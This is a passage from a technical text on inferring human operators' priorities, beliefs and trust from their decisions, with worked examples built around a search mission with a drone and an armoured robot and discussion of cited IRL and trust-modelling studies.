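They tested IPL on eight simulated control tasks, using comparisons made by people. They count it as equal to or better than their own version with a reward network on six of the eight. That count includes near-ties. By average score alone, the version with a reward network was ahead on six, usually by less than three points. The case for IPL is that it performs about as well with a simpler design. It had about 279,000 parameters, against 2.9 million for Preference Transformer, which it beat on five tasks, and its results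 varied less between training runs.

IPL is a specific algorithm, although people sometimes use the name for any method of inferring preferences from behaviour. It suits the search mission less well than a regression on two weights, because it returns one Q-function and the machine needs a probability for each candidate w. The Q-function also depends on how the training missions worked. If a new robot deploys in 3 seconds instead of 15, the machine must recover the rewards and then plan again. Methods of this kind usually need thousands of comparisons, far more than one operator is likely to provide.

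### What varied missions can settle

More data of the same kind may never determine an operator's priorities. With equal costs, the earlier threshold implies that an operator sends the robot when w is above 1/(1 + p), which is 0.77 at p = 0.3, 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 0.59 at p = 0.7. Perfectly consistent operators with weights of 0.60 and 0.70 therefore both go in unprotected at 0.3 and both send the robot at 0.7. Observing them at a thousand sites with those two threat levels would not distinguish them, but observing them at one site at 0.5 would, because only the operator with w = 0.70 sends the robot there.

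Changing the threat level alone can't separate operators with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, because neither ever gains by sending the robot. The designer has to change the costs as well. If deployment takes about 3 seconds instead of 15, its cost falls from 10 to 2, and the threshold for w at p = 0.5 drops to 0.29, so only the operator with w = 0.4 sends the robot.

Real operators are inconsistent, which makes their choices more informative in one respect, since the frequency of each choice depends on how much better one option is. But it also adds κ as a second unknown. The log-odds of sending the robot are

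10κ × (w(1 + p) − 1)

Suppose an operator decides without advice at many sites with threat level p = 0.5 and sends the robot 73% of the time, so the log-odds of sending it are 1. This fits both an operator with w = 0.7 and κ = 2 and one with w = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, who cares more about health and chooses less consistently. At p = 0.3, the first would send the robot 14% of the time and the second 55%. Two threat levels are enough in principle to tell such operators apart, because the log-odds are linear in p and two points determine a line. Doubling both costs at p = 0.5 would not help, because both operators would then have log-odds of 2.

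With forty decisions, twenty at each of these two threat levels, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error in w of about 0.014 for the first operator and 0.09 for the second. The standard error in κ is about 0.6 for the first operator and 0.5 for the second, which is as large as the second operator's κ. Moving the sites to threat levels of 0.1 and 0.9 would reduce the second operator's standard errors to about 0.07 for w and 0.16 for κ, so the spread of conditions matters a lot when the operator is inconsistent.

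The same reasoning applies to motives that the model leaves out. An operator may dislike the robot because it is noisy, regardless of the delay. If deployment always takes 15 seconds, the machine's estimate of the operator's concern for time will include this dislike. Missions with different deployment times can separate the two, because changing the deployment time changes only the penalty for delay.

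### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which option is best, so the scale is arbitrary, and by convention the search mission's two weights add up to 1.

The ambiguity is wider in some settings. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies choices like those of a shopper who picks a bundle of goods at known prices within a budget. Afriat's theorem gives linear inequalities that test whether a finite record of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function. The choices depend only on how the utility ranks bundles, so any increasing transformation of a utility that fits will also fit. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best estimate is not useful in this setting and estimates a set of utilities instead. The search mission has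 less ambiguity because its outcomes involve chance. The operator weighs a risk of injury against a delay that is certain, so squaring the costs, for example, could change which option is better on average.

When decisions affect later states, potential shaping is another source of ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the total added depends only on the starting state and not on the actions chosen. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP.

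This causes trouble when an estimated reward is used for a new mission. Take an operator with w = 0.7 who has trained only at sites with a threat probability of 0.5. The penalty for an injury is 7, so the operator expects to lose 3.5 by going in unprotected and 3 by sending the robot. A second operator doesn't mind injuries but dislikes going in without the robot, with a fixed penalty of 3.5. The two behave identically in training, down to how often they make mistakes. At a site with a threat probability of 0.2, the first expects to lose 1.4 by going in unprotected and does so, while the second still expects to lose 3.5 and sends the robot.

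The second reward is a shaped version of the first. It moves the penalty from the injury to the action that may lead to it, and averages that penalty over the training conditions. If the added term depended on the actual next state, it would adjust to the new threat level. Because it is instead a fixed average for each action, it reflects the training threat level in every new mission. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards which fit observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour when the transition probabilities change.

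Comparisons between recordings can rule out some shaped rewards that the operator's decisions cannot. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ at the end of a recording minus Φ at the start to its total reward. If two recordings start in the same state but end in states with different Φ, shaping therefore changes their total rewards by different amounts, which changes the predicted probability that the operator prefers each one.

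Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given softmax policy. They assume an operator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to softmax choices over long-term values. The observer knows the exact choice probabilities, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the size λ of the bonus, which plays the role of 1/κ. Then, for any function v of the state, the reward

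r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy π, and v is the operator's value function. The data put no restriction on v. With two actions, as in the search mission, there are two unknown rewards per state and only one independent choice probability, so half of the numbers remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

The simplest solution sets v to zero and makes the reward proportional to the logarithm of how often the operator takes each action. It fits any behaviour perfectly, but assumes the operator cares only about the current step. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly make this assumption. The search-mission model makes it explicit by scoring only the current site.

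Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or under two different discount factors, identifies the reward up to an added constant, provided the reward stays the same. A designer can easily change the transition probabilities in simulation. The designer can't set how much a person discounts the future, but could announce that each site has, say, a 10% chance of being the last. Mathematically, this works like a lower discount factor if the operator believes the announcement and takes it into account.

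The other way to settle the question is to restrict the reward. Rawat and Rust describe two common restrictions. One is to use a formula with few parameters, and the other is to fix the reward of one action in each state at a value the analyst already knows. The search mission uses a formula with one weight, which excludes the operator whose only objection is to going in without the robot. If a restriction is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make bad predictions elsewhere. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions hold for every reward consistent with the data, so a machine doesn't always need to find the true reward.

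### Learning across a series of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who brings the same priorities to many tasks. In each task, the person maximises their own hidden reward θ plus a known task reward R. The paper's example is a driver who keeps the same standards of courtesy whether parking or getting to work.

Doubling θ while the known reward R stays fixed can change what the person does, so the scale of θ is no longer arbitrary. Amin and colleagues prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

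When the machine can design the tasks, it can find θ by repeated halving. In the proof, the person starts in some state and either stays there or moves to a reference state with a reward of zero. The machine adds a known reward R for staying. If the person stays, θ + R is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. Each choice halves the range of possible values for θ, and one task can test every state at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven tasks reduce the error to below 0.01. In general, the number of tasks grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

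If the machine has no control over the tasks, it may never learn θ, because the same uninformative task could come up every day. It can still limit its mistakes. It keeps an ellipsoid of weights that might be correct and acts on the one at the centre. When its plan falls short by more than ε, the person shows it the best behaviour, which rules out about half of the ellipsoid. The number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of weights. For an assistant, this guarantee may be more useful than a guarantee of learning θ, since an error about priorities does no harm in tasks where it doesn't affect the plan.

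Both results assume that demonstrations are exactly optimal, that θ never changes, and that the machine knows how every task works. A person who is still learning the task violates the first assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an observer knows only that a learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best action but has no guarantee of recovering the full reward.

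### Choosing the next mission

Repeated halving also works in the search mission if the operator is perfectly consistent and w lies between 0.5 and 1. The first site should have a threat probability of 0.33, which puts the threshold at 0.75. If the operator sends the robot, the next site should have a probability of 0.14, which moves the threshold to 0.875. After six sites, the remaining range is less than 0.01 wide. Forty sites with evenly spaced thresholds fixed in advance would leave a range 0.012 wide.

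A single slip ruins this procedure, because it discards half of the range and never goes back. For an inconsistent operator, the machine can choose the site with the highest expected information instead. This is the average drop in its uncertainty about w, and it equals

H(average chance of sending the robot) − average of H(chance of sending the robot | w)

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures in bits how unpredictable a yes-or-no decision is. Both averages use the machine's current belief. For a machine that gives equal probability to w = 0.60 and w = 0.70, and so has one bit of uncertainty, the results are:

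| Threat probability | Expected information if κ = 1 | Expected information if κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.09 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.10 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.09 bits | 0.15 bits |

For the more consistent operator, one well-chosen site provides most of the information needed about the weight, while a badly chosen one provides almost none. The choice matters less for the less consistent operator, but it still makes a difference. If the true weight is 0.70 and κ is 1, reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes an average of about 11 sites at a threat probability of 0.6 and about 21 at 0.3. The best threat level also depends on κ, so when κ is uncertain, the machine should average over its possible values too.

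The same formula can rank pairs of recordings. A pair is useful if operators with different weights would confidently give different answers. The second term matters here because an answer can be hard to predict without being informative. If two recordings are almost identical, every operator will choose between them at random, so the answer is as unpredictable as possible but provides no information about w.

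Hejna and Sadigh note that designers often choose comparisons by such active methods, but in their own tests of how performance depends on the amount of data, they drew pairs at random. When a simulated robot had to press a button, the score with a reward network fell from 66 with 500 comparisons to 49 with 1,000, then reached 78 with 4,000. They suggest that some random sets were easier to learn from than others. Scores varied widely between training runs, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the calculations above in suggesting that the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much can be learned from them.

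In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) choose the mission itself. An observer wants to know which of several types of agent it is watching, and may add payments for certain actions in certain places. All types face the same payments but respond differently. The method predicts each type's response, calculates how uncertain the observer would remain after watching, and adjusts the payments to reduce the sum of that uncertainty and a penalty for the money spent. The types may differ in skill as well as in priorities. Wei and colleagues mention a test that separates remote robot operators by proficiency, in which all the operators want to finish the job but some control the robot better.

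Their main experiment used a simulated grid of 100 squares with 12 targets and 12 imperfect sensors. Five types of agent differed in how reliably they moved, how much they valued red and yellow flags, and how much they disliked delay. The method could set payments at 20 randomly chosen squares. Without payments, the observer named the correct type 28.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and it mistook two types for a third. With the chosen payments, it was right 57.1% of the time, and its remaining uncertainty about the type fell from 2.05 bits to 0.87.

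That is a large gain, but it doesn't show how many missions a designer would save, since the experiment measured accuracy at a fixed length. The baseline had no payments, so any payments that disturbed the agents' routines might have produced some of the same gain. The observer sampled its guess from its posterior instead of naming the most probable type, which lowers both percentages. The agents were also programs that followed the same softmax rule the method used to predict them.

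With human operators, the payment would be something like bonus points for each minute saved. The machine would then need an accurate value for how much the operator cares about points. Wei and colleagues' framework lets each type value the same payment differently, but the designer has to specify those values beforehand. If an operator ignores the bonus but the designer assumed they would want it, the machine will treat each decision to send the robot as a sacrifice of points for safety and will overestimate w.

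## Operators who are misinformed or still learning

The calculations so far assume that the operator believes the drone's reports. If the drone reports a threat probability of 0.3, the operator in the model weighs a 0.3 chance of injury against the delay. But operators may distrust the drone, misread its display, or misjudge how often its warnings are correct. The machine observes only the operator's decision, which then depends on both what the operator values and what they believe about the site.

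### The same choices from different beliefs

Let d be the threat probability that the drone reports, and suppose the drone is accurate. Operator A has a health weight w of 0.75 and a rationality coefficient κ of 1, and takes the report at face value. Operator B has w = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, and believes every threat is three times as likely as the drone reports. Their log-odds of sending the armoured robot are

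A: 10 × (0.75 × (1 + d) − 1) = 7.5d − 2.5

B: 5 × (0.5 × (1 + 3d) − 1) = 7.5d − 2.5

A and B therefore send the robot equally often at every site with a threat level up to one third, so we can't distinguish them by observing such sites, however many there are. Above one third, B is already certain of a threat and can't become more worried, so their choices differ. At d = 0.6, A sends the robot 88% of the time and B sends it 50% of the time.

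Higher threat levels don't help with an operator who underestimates threats. Operator C in the table below has the same log-odds as A at every threat level from 0 to 1.

| Operator | Health weight w | κ | Threat the operator believes in | True threat above which the robot is worth sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1 | d | 0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3d | never |
| C | 0.9 | 2.5 | d/3 | 0.11 |

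If an operator multiplies every threat by c, the log-odds are 10κwc × d − 10κ(1 − w). Decisions at many sites are enough to estimate the slope and the intercept, but these two values can't determine the three unknowns κ, w and c. Varying the deployment time, which helped with well-informed operators, only rescales the second term, so it can't separate them.

The three operators need different help. At a site with a true threat of 0.4, A's expected penalty is 3 for going in unprotected and 2.5 for sending the robot, so A should send the robot. B's expected penalty is 2 for going in unprotected and 5 for sending the robot, so B should go in. A machine that mistakes B for A will recommend the robot, which is 3 points worse by B's own priorities. B needs a better estimate of the threat instead.

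The simplest remedy is to ask operators how likely they think a threat is. If B says 0.6 when the drone reports 0.2, then c is 3, and the slope and intercept give the other two unknowns. This works only if operators state the probability they used to decide, and some may just repeat the drone's figure. The question could also make them reconsider, so it is probably safer to ask after the decision, and only at some sites.

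A designer can also change what operators see. Suppose a camera image shows the threat plainly, so every operator is certain of it, and deployment takes 45 seconds instead of 15. A then sends the robot half the time, B about 1% of the time and C practically always. The designer could show operators the drone's track record between missions. If this convinced B that the drone is accurate, B's chance of sending the robot at d = 0.3 would fall from 44% to 15%, while A's would stay at 44%.

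### Operators who can't see the whole situation

Even an operator with a perfectly accurate view of the drone doesn't know whether a site holds a threat. Most early IRL methods assumed that the person did know the true state, which makes gathering information look like a waste of time.

Suppose the operator can order a second scan that is right 90% of the time. At d = 0.3, A's best choice without the scan is to go in unprotected, with an expected penalty of 2.25. With the scan, A sends the robot only if the scan shows a threat, and the expected penalty falls to about 1.08. A would accept up to about 7 seconds of delay for that reduction. A method that assumes A already knows what is inside would treat the scan as useless to A, and would infer from the delay that A hardly cares about time.

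Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, adapted IRL to people who act on a belief instead of a known state. Their method takes as input every part of the POMDP except the reward, plus either the expert's policy or recordings of the expert's actions and observations.

When the policy is available, Choi and Kim represent it as a finite state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and has an arrow to the next node for each possible observation. As in Ng and Russell's method, the reward must make the expert's behaviour at least as good as any deviation. But the comparison covers every belief that can arise at a node, and a deviation can change both the action and the arrows. With five nodes and three observations, there are 125 ways to set the arrows leaving one node for each action. They therefore use approximations.

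When only recordings are available, the program reconstructs the expert's belief after each observation and uses it to calculate the expected features of each step. It then follows Abbeel and Ng's procedure, using beliefs instead of states. This is much slower because every round requires solving a POMDP. Choi and Kim report useful results on several standard test problems.

Their method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the machine has an accurate model of the environment. It also uses the correct model to reconstruct the expert's belief, so it can handle an operator who doesn't know what is inside a building but not one who misjudges what the drone's reports mean. It would treat B's overestimate of threats as concern for health.

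### Estimating beliefs and priorities together

Inverse rational control allows the person's model of the world to be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies it to foraging animals, which it treats as acting optimally under possibly mistaken assumptions. The method estimates the animal's rewards and costs, and its assumptions about how the hidden parts of the world change. For each candidate set of these unknowns, the method computes how such an animal would update its belief and act. It then adjusts the candidate by gradient descent to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

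*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends this to tasks with continuous quantities such as position, and searches an ensemble of agents with different parameters for the best match. An experimenter can record what the agent did and where things were, but not what the agent perceived. A 2020 paper with the same title therefore averages the probability of the actions over everything the agent might have perceived. It reports recovering both the reward and the agent's internal model, and says it is the first to do so for this class of problems.

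Inverse rational control searches for the most probable parameters, so it would not separate A, B and C in the original search mission, where all three make the recorded decisions equally probable. The method needs a task in which different beliefs lead to different behaviour.

The second scan provides one. Suppose it takes 5 seconds, and operators choose by softmax among scanning, sending the robot and going in unprotected, then act on any scan result without error. At d = 0.3, A orders the scan 44% of the time, B 20% and C 54%. B has little use for the scan because, with a health weight of 0.5, B would do best to go in unprotected whatever it showed. Operators' choices about gathering information are therefore good evidence about what they believe.

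Krishnamurthy covers a related problem, in which an observer watches when an agent stops collecting evidence and infers the penalties it faced for continuing and for stopping. Here, the number of scans an operator orders before acting would help the assistant infer how the operator trades time against certainty.

Economists have studied the joint problem in more general terms. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when rewards, beliefs about transitions and the discount factor must all be estimated. With ten states and two actions, there are 211 unknowns, but the person's choice probabilities provide only 10 numbers. As when only the reward is unknown, researchers usually restrict the reward to a formula with few parameters, and here they do the same for beliefs. In the nested fixed point algorithm, an inner loop solves the planning problem for given parameter values and calculates how probable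 the observed choices and transitions are under them. An outer loop adjusts the values to raise that probability.

A second common assumption, which would be wrong for B and C, is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst can then estimate those probabilities from the records and treat them as the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without modelling them, make this assumption implicitly.

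The opposite approach is to study people whose reward is known and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis servers, who presumably want to win the game. Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing and used a restricted formula for beliefs. They could then estimate how servers thought each serve direction affected their chances of winning. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If professionals misjudge the odds in a situation they face every week, a searcher who has used a drone for an hour may well do so too.

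A designer could apply this to the search mission by giving some practice missions a fixed scoring rule, such as one equivalent to w = 0.75. If B tries to maximise the score but still triples every threat, B's log-odds become 11.25d − 1.25. With w known, the slope and intercept give c = 3 and κ = 0.5. The machine can then use this c to interpret missions in which B follows their own priorities, provided B misreads the drone in the same way in both kinds of mission.

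### Can behaviour reveal irrational people's preferences?

All of these methods assume that people act more or less sensibly on what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn from behaviour without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes, and the observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

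An operator who sends in the robot at every high-threat site and at no others may value health and time and plan well. They may also want injuries and delays but always choose the worst option by their own standards, or they may want nothing and act out of habit. Every reward fits this behaviour if the planner ignores rewards and always produces the same behaviour.

Observing more missions wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine adopts, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward that behaviour alone can't rule out.

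Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer can't identify the operator's real priorities by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The habit explanation adds almost nothing to that description, so it is close to the minimum. A realistic account of someone's biases is longer because it contains additional information. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so an operator with opposite priorities is about as simple as the real one.

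These simplicity results are only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the realistic explanation could be the shortest. But this is little help to a designer, because there is no agreed way to choose the language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners that can't come from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

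The search-mission model assumes that operators dislike injuries and delays, care about nothing else, and choose the better option at least as often as the worse one. Few people would object to the first and last assumptions. Together, the three rule out the operator who wants injuries and the one who wants nothing, but they don't distinguish between A, B and C, who all act sensibly given their beliefs.

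A limit on how badly operators misread threats would narrow the possibilities further. An operator who behaves like A must have w = 3/(3 + c). If c is between 2/3 and 1.5, then w is between 0.67 and 0.82, and the robot becomes worth sending at a true threat between 0.22 and 0.5. The machine can then make the right recommendation at sites where the true threat is below 0.22 or above 0.5 without knowing w exactly, though it still can't verify the limit from decisions alone.

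Designers can replace some assumptions about planning with data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on behaviour from tasks whose rewards are known. One part of the network turns several recordings into a compact description of the task, and another uses it to predict the reward in any state. Training reduces the squared prediction error. The method doesn't need a model of how people plan, so it can learn from people who plan badly or who gesture at what they want.

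Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method becomes as accurate as the recordings allow. It also came close to the maximum score on an existing test of reward inference from suboptimal behaviour. However, the method requires new operators to behave like those in the training data.

Even then, the best possible prediction may not be useful. If operators like A and B were equally common and their recordings came only from sites with threats up to one third, a network trained on squared error would predict w = 0.625 for both, which is wrong for each of them. The designer also has to know the rewards in the training data. In a game with a scoring rule, that means assuming the players are trying to score well. That assumption doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, but it is much easier to defend than a complete theory of human error. A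 designer can make it more plausible by paying players according to their score.

### Operators who improve with practice

Operators also learn from one mission to the next, so a single set of beliefs may not fit the whole record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who watches someone learn and tries to infer their reward. The observer's ability to recover the reward depends on what it can assume about how the person learns.

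The weaker assumption is vanishing regret. A learner's regret is the total reward they have missed compared with always taking the best action, and it vanishes if the average per decision shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's previous action is the best one. Its loss at each step equals the learner's loss one step earlier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's regret.

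But the observer can't recover the reward this way. Suppose an operator sends the robot at every site with a certain threat level, from the first mission to the last. Sending the robot and going without it might each have a reward of 0.5, or sending it might have a reward of 1 and going without it 0. The operator has no regret in either case. Whatever the observer estimates, its error averages at least 0.35 per step in at least one of the two cases, however many missions it watches. The observer can still give advice at the same kind of site, because that only requires knowing the best action. But if deployment becomes slower, it also needs to know how much better the robot was, and it can't learn that from the operator's choices.

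The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses by softmax, using estimated rewards that approach the true ones. The total error in those estimates must grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Such a learner keeps trying every option, and how often they choose the worse one shows how much worse it is. With two options, the observer's estimate is

difference in reward = log(share of decisions for one option ÷ share for the other) ÷ κ

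This gives only the difference between the rewards, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix their sum. With the sum fixed, they prove that the observer's average error in the rewards themselves shrinks towards zero, as long as every option keeps a reasonable share of the choices. For tasks with several states, the observer keeps separate counts for each state and estimates long-term values instead of immediate rewards.

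The proof splits the observer's error into two parts. The first is sampling error. Because the learner's choices are random, the observed shares differ from the learner's average choice probabilities by an amount that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions. The second part arises because the learner bases early decisions on poor estimates, so these average probabilities differ from those of someone who has finished learning. This difference is at most κ/2 times the learner's average error so far. The proof then converts errors in probabilities into errors in rewards, which involves dividing by the probability of the rarest option, so the reward of an option that the operator almost never chooses remains hard to estimate.

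This method gives early and late decisions equal weight, and doesn't need to discard the early ones because their influence fades as the record grows. With a short record, the best choice depends on how quickly the operator learns. Suppose the operator's error after n decisions is proportional to 1/√n. Using only the second half of the record reduces the part of the error that comes from the operator by about 41%, but increases the sampling error by about the same percentage. If the operator's error falls faster, as 1/n, more than half of their total error over 120 decisions comes from the first ten, so dropping a short warm-up is enough. If it falls much more slowly than 1/√n, the operator's part of the error eventually exceeds the sampling error, and early missions should count for less.

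The guarantee also requires κ to be known and constant. Operators probably become more consistent with practice, and a machine that ignores this change will misestimate how much they care about the difference between the options.

Modelling what the operator learns can be better than discarding data. Suppose B gradually comes to trust the drone, and c falls from 3 in the first mission to 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. Suppose also that no site has a threat above one third. A machine that assumes B's beliefs are correct would tend to estimate w as 0.75, then 0.6, then 0.5. Only the last estimate is right, so averaging over the missions would make B look too cautious. But the intercept of the log-odds is −2.5 in all three missions. If the machine allows c to change and assumes it reaches 1 by the end, it can use the early missions to estimate the intercept and the last one to estimate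 the slope.

The same decline could mean that B really cares less about health than before. If w had fallen from 0.75 to 0.5 with κ fixed at 1, the intercept would have moved from −2.5 to −5, which the machine could detect with enough decisions. If κ may change as well, the machine can no longer use the decisions to distinguish the two explanations, and the designer would need to ask B for a few threat estimates in each mission.

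## Tracking the joint state of operator and machine

An operator's priorities usually stay the same throughout a mission, but their trust, workload and attention can change from minute to minute. To track these, the machine has to combine new evidence with older evidence that gradually goes out of date.

### Designing the joint state

In the search mission, the machine observes the site number, health and time left directly, so it needs a belief only about whether a threat is inside, the operator's trust and the health weight w. If a designer allows for 40 sites, 20 levels of health, 25 minutes on the clock, two possibilities for the threat, five levels of trust and ten values of w, there are two million joint states. But because the machine always observes which of the 20,000 combinations of site, health and time it is in, it only has to store 100 probabilities at a time, one for each combination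 of threat, trust and w.

Every extra hidden variable multiplies that number. Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, describe a factory robot whose state includes the assigned task, its distance from a worker, and what each of them is doing. The state also includes the worker's motivation and aggression, with three levels each. By their formula, the model has 36 × (ρσ)³ states, where ρ and σ set the number of levels for the task and activity variables. Four levels each give about 147,000 states, and six give 1.7 million. They tested the design only in simulation, so it remains unclear whether a robot could measure a worker's aggression well enough to justify the extra states.

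A hidden variable is worth including if different values call for different help and it affects something the machine can observe. If an operator's mood changes neither their decisions nor any sensor reading, the machine's belief about it will never improve.

### Prediction and correction

The machine updates its belief b in two steps. It first predicts how the hidden state may have changed since the last observation:

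predicted(s′) = sum over all states s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

It then corrects the prediction using the new observation o:

new b(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × predicted(s′) ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

The correction works like the earlier update for w. That update needed no prediction step because w was fixed.

Take a hidden variable with two values, performing well and performing badly, much like the one in the firefighter game. Suppose each condition persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and a detector identifies the current condition correctly 67% of the time. The machine starts with a probability of 0.80 that the operator is performing well. The prediction lowers this to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, because the operator may have got worse in the meantime. If the detector then gives a warning, the probability becomes

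0.74 × 0.33 ÷ (0.74 × 0.33 + 0.26 × 0.67) = 0.58

Two more warnings give the following results.

| Warning | Probability of good performance before | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

After one warning, the operator is still probably performing well, because good performance was much more likely to begin with and the detector gives a false warning a third of the time when performance is good. If a needless takeover is as bad as leaving a struggling operator in control, the machine should take over when the probability of good performance falls below 0.5, which happens at the second warning. One warning would be enough only if leaving a struggling operator in control were at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless takeover.

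Waiting also gives the machine another reading, which it might not get after a takeover. If the detector reports good performance after the first warning, the probability goes back up to 0.73.

Old evidence counts for longer when the hidden state is more persistent. In this example, each prediction moves the belief 20% of the way towards 0.5. An endless series of warnings can't lower the probability of good performance below about 0.10, because the operator may have recovered since the last reading. If each condition persisted with probability 0.99, three warnings would lower the probability more slowly, to 0.65, 0.48 and 0.31, but a long series could bring it down to about 0.01. A designer should therefore give skill a higher persistence than workload.

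The calculation treats each reading as independent evidence, as it does each of the operator's decisions, so three false warnings caused by the same glare on a camera would count as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Trust

Researchers estimate trust more often than any other operator variable, according to a review in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026). Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues described an early example, a table-clearing robot, in 2018 and developed it further in 2020. Their POMDP had a few discrete levels of trust, which the robot inferred from people's interventions and their own ratings.

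Trust can also be modeled as a continuous quantity that follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Suppose α = 6 and β = 4, so mean trust is 0.6, and a success adds 1 while a failure adds 3. One success raises mean trust to 0.64, and one failure lowers it to 0.46. With α = 60 and β = 40, the same failure lowers it only to 0.58. Trust therefore becomes harder to change as experience accumulates, whereas in a model that switches between two trust levels with fixed probabilities, a failure on the hundredth mission has the same effect as one on the first.

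*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) used two levels. In each of 60 trials in a simulated hospital, online participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or drove it by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made by itself. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers fitted the model to pooled data from 16 people.

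In the high-trust state, people sent the robot on 100% of simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones. In the low-trust state, they sent it on 51% and 46%.

| Event | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot fails, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot fails, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
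| Robot fails, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person drives the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

With these numbers, the belief update starts from an estimated 0.06 probability of high trust. If a person sends the robot on three simple deliveries and all three succeed, the probability rises to 0.30, 0.57 and then 0.78. If the person then drives the robot on the next simple delivery, it drops to 0, because in this model a person with high trust never drives on a simple delivery. People occasionally act out of character, so a designer using the model live should replace the zeros with small probabilities.

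The comparison between messages is less certain than it looks in the table. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, the study would have produced only about 240 failures, or 60 per message, and the model divides those between two trust states. The difference between 0.83 for a short explanation and 0.88 for a denial could easily be chance. Mangalindan and colleagues also advise against denials when the robot is at fault.

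More trust wasn't better for the participants' scores, either. Participants earned 50 points when the robot made a delivery on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 when they drove it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, and participants would have scored more on deliveries by always driving. A machine that used this model to maximise trust would have encouraged them to send the robot instead.

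People also differ in how their trust changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a group of simulated robots searching for survivors and reported when their trust went up or down. The researchers fitted a model in which trust could respond differently to good and bad performance, then sorted participants into three groups they called ambivalent (59%), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%).

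Models fitted to one person's first session sometimes predicted their second session poorly. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group model's largest error was smaller than the largest error of the individual models. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the individual models overfitting to peculiarities of the first session. That is plausible, but the optimistic group had only about four people, and the largest error among four people tends to be smaller than the largest among everyone.

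### Workload and perceived risk

An operator may ignore advice because they distrust it or because they are too busy to read it. These cases call for different help, because an explanation may persuade an operator who distrusts the advice but gives a busy one more to read.

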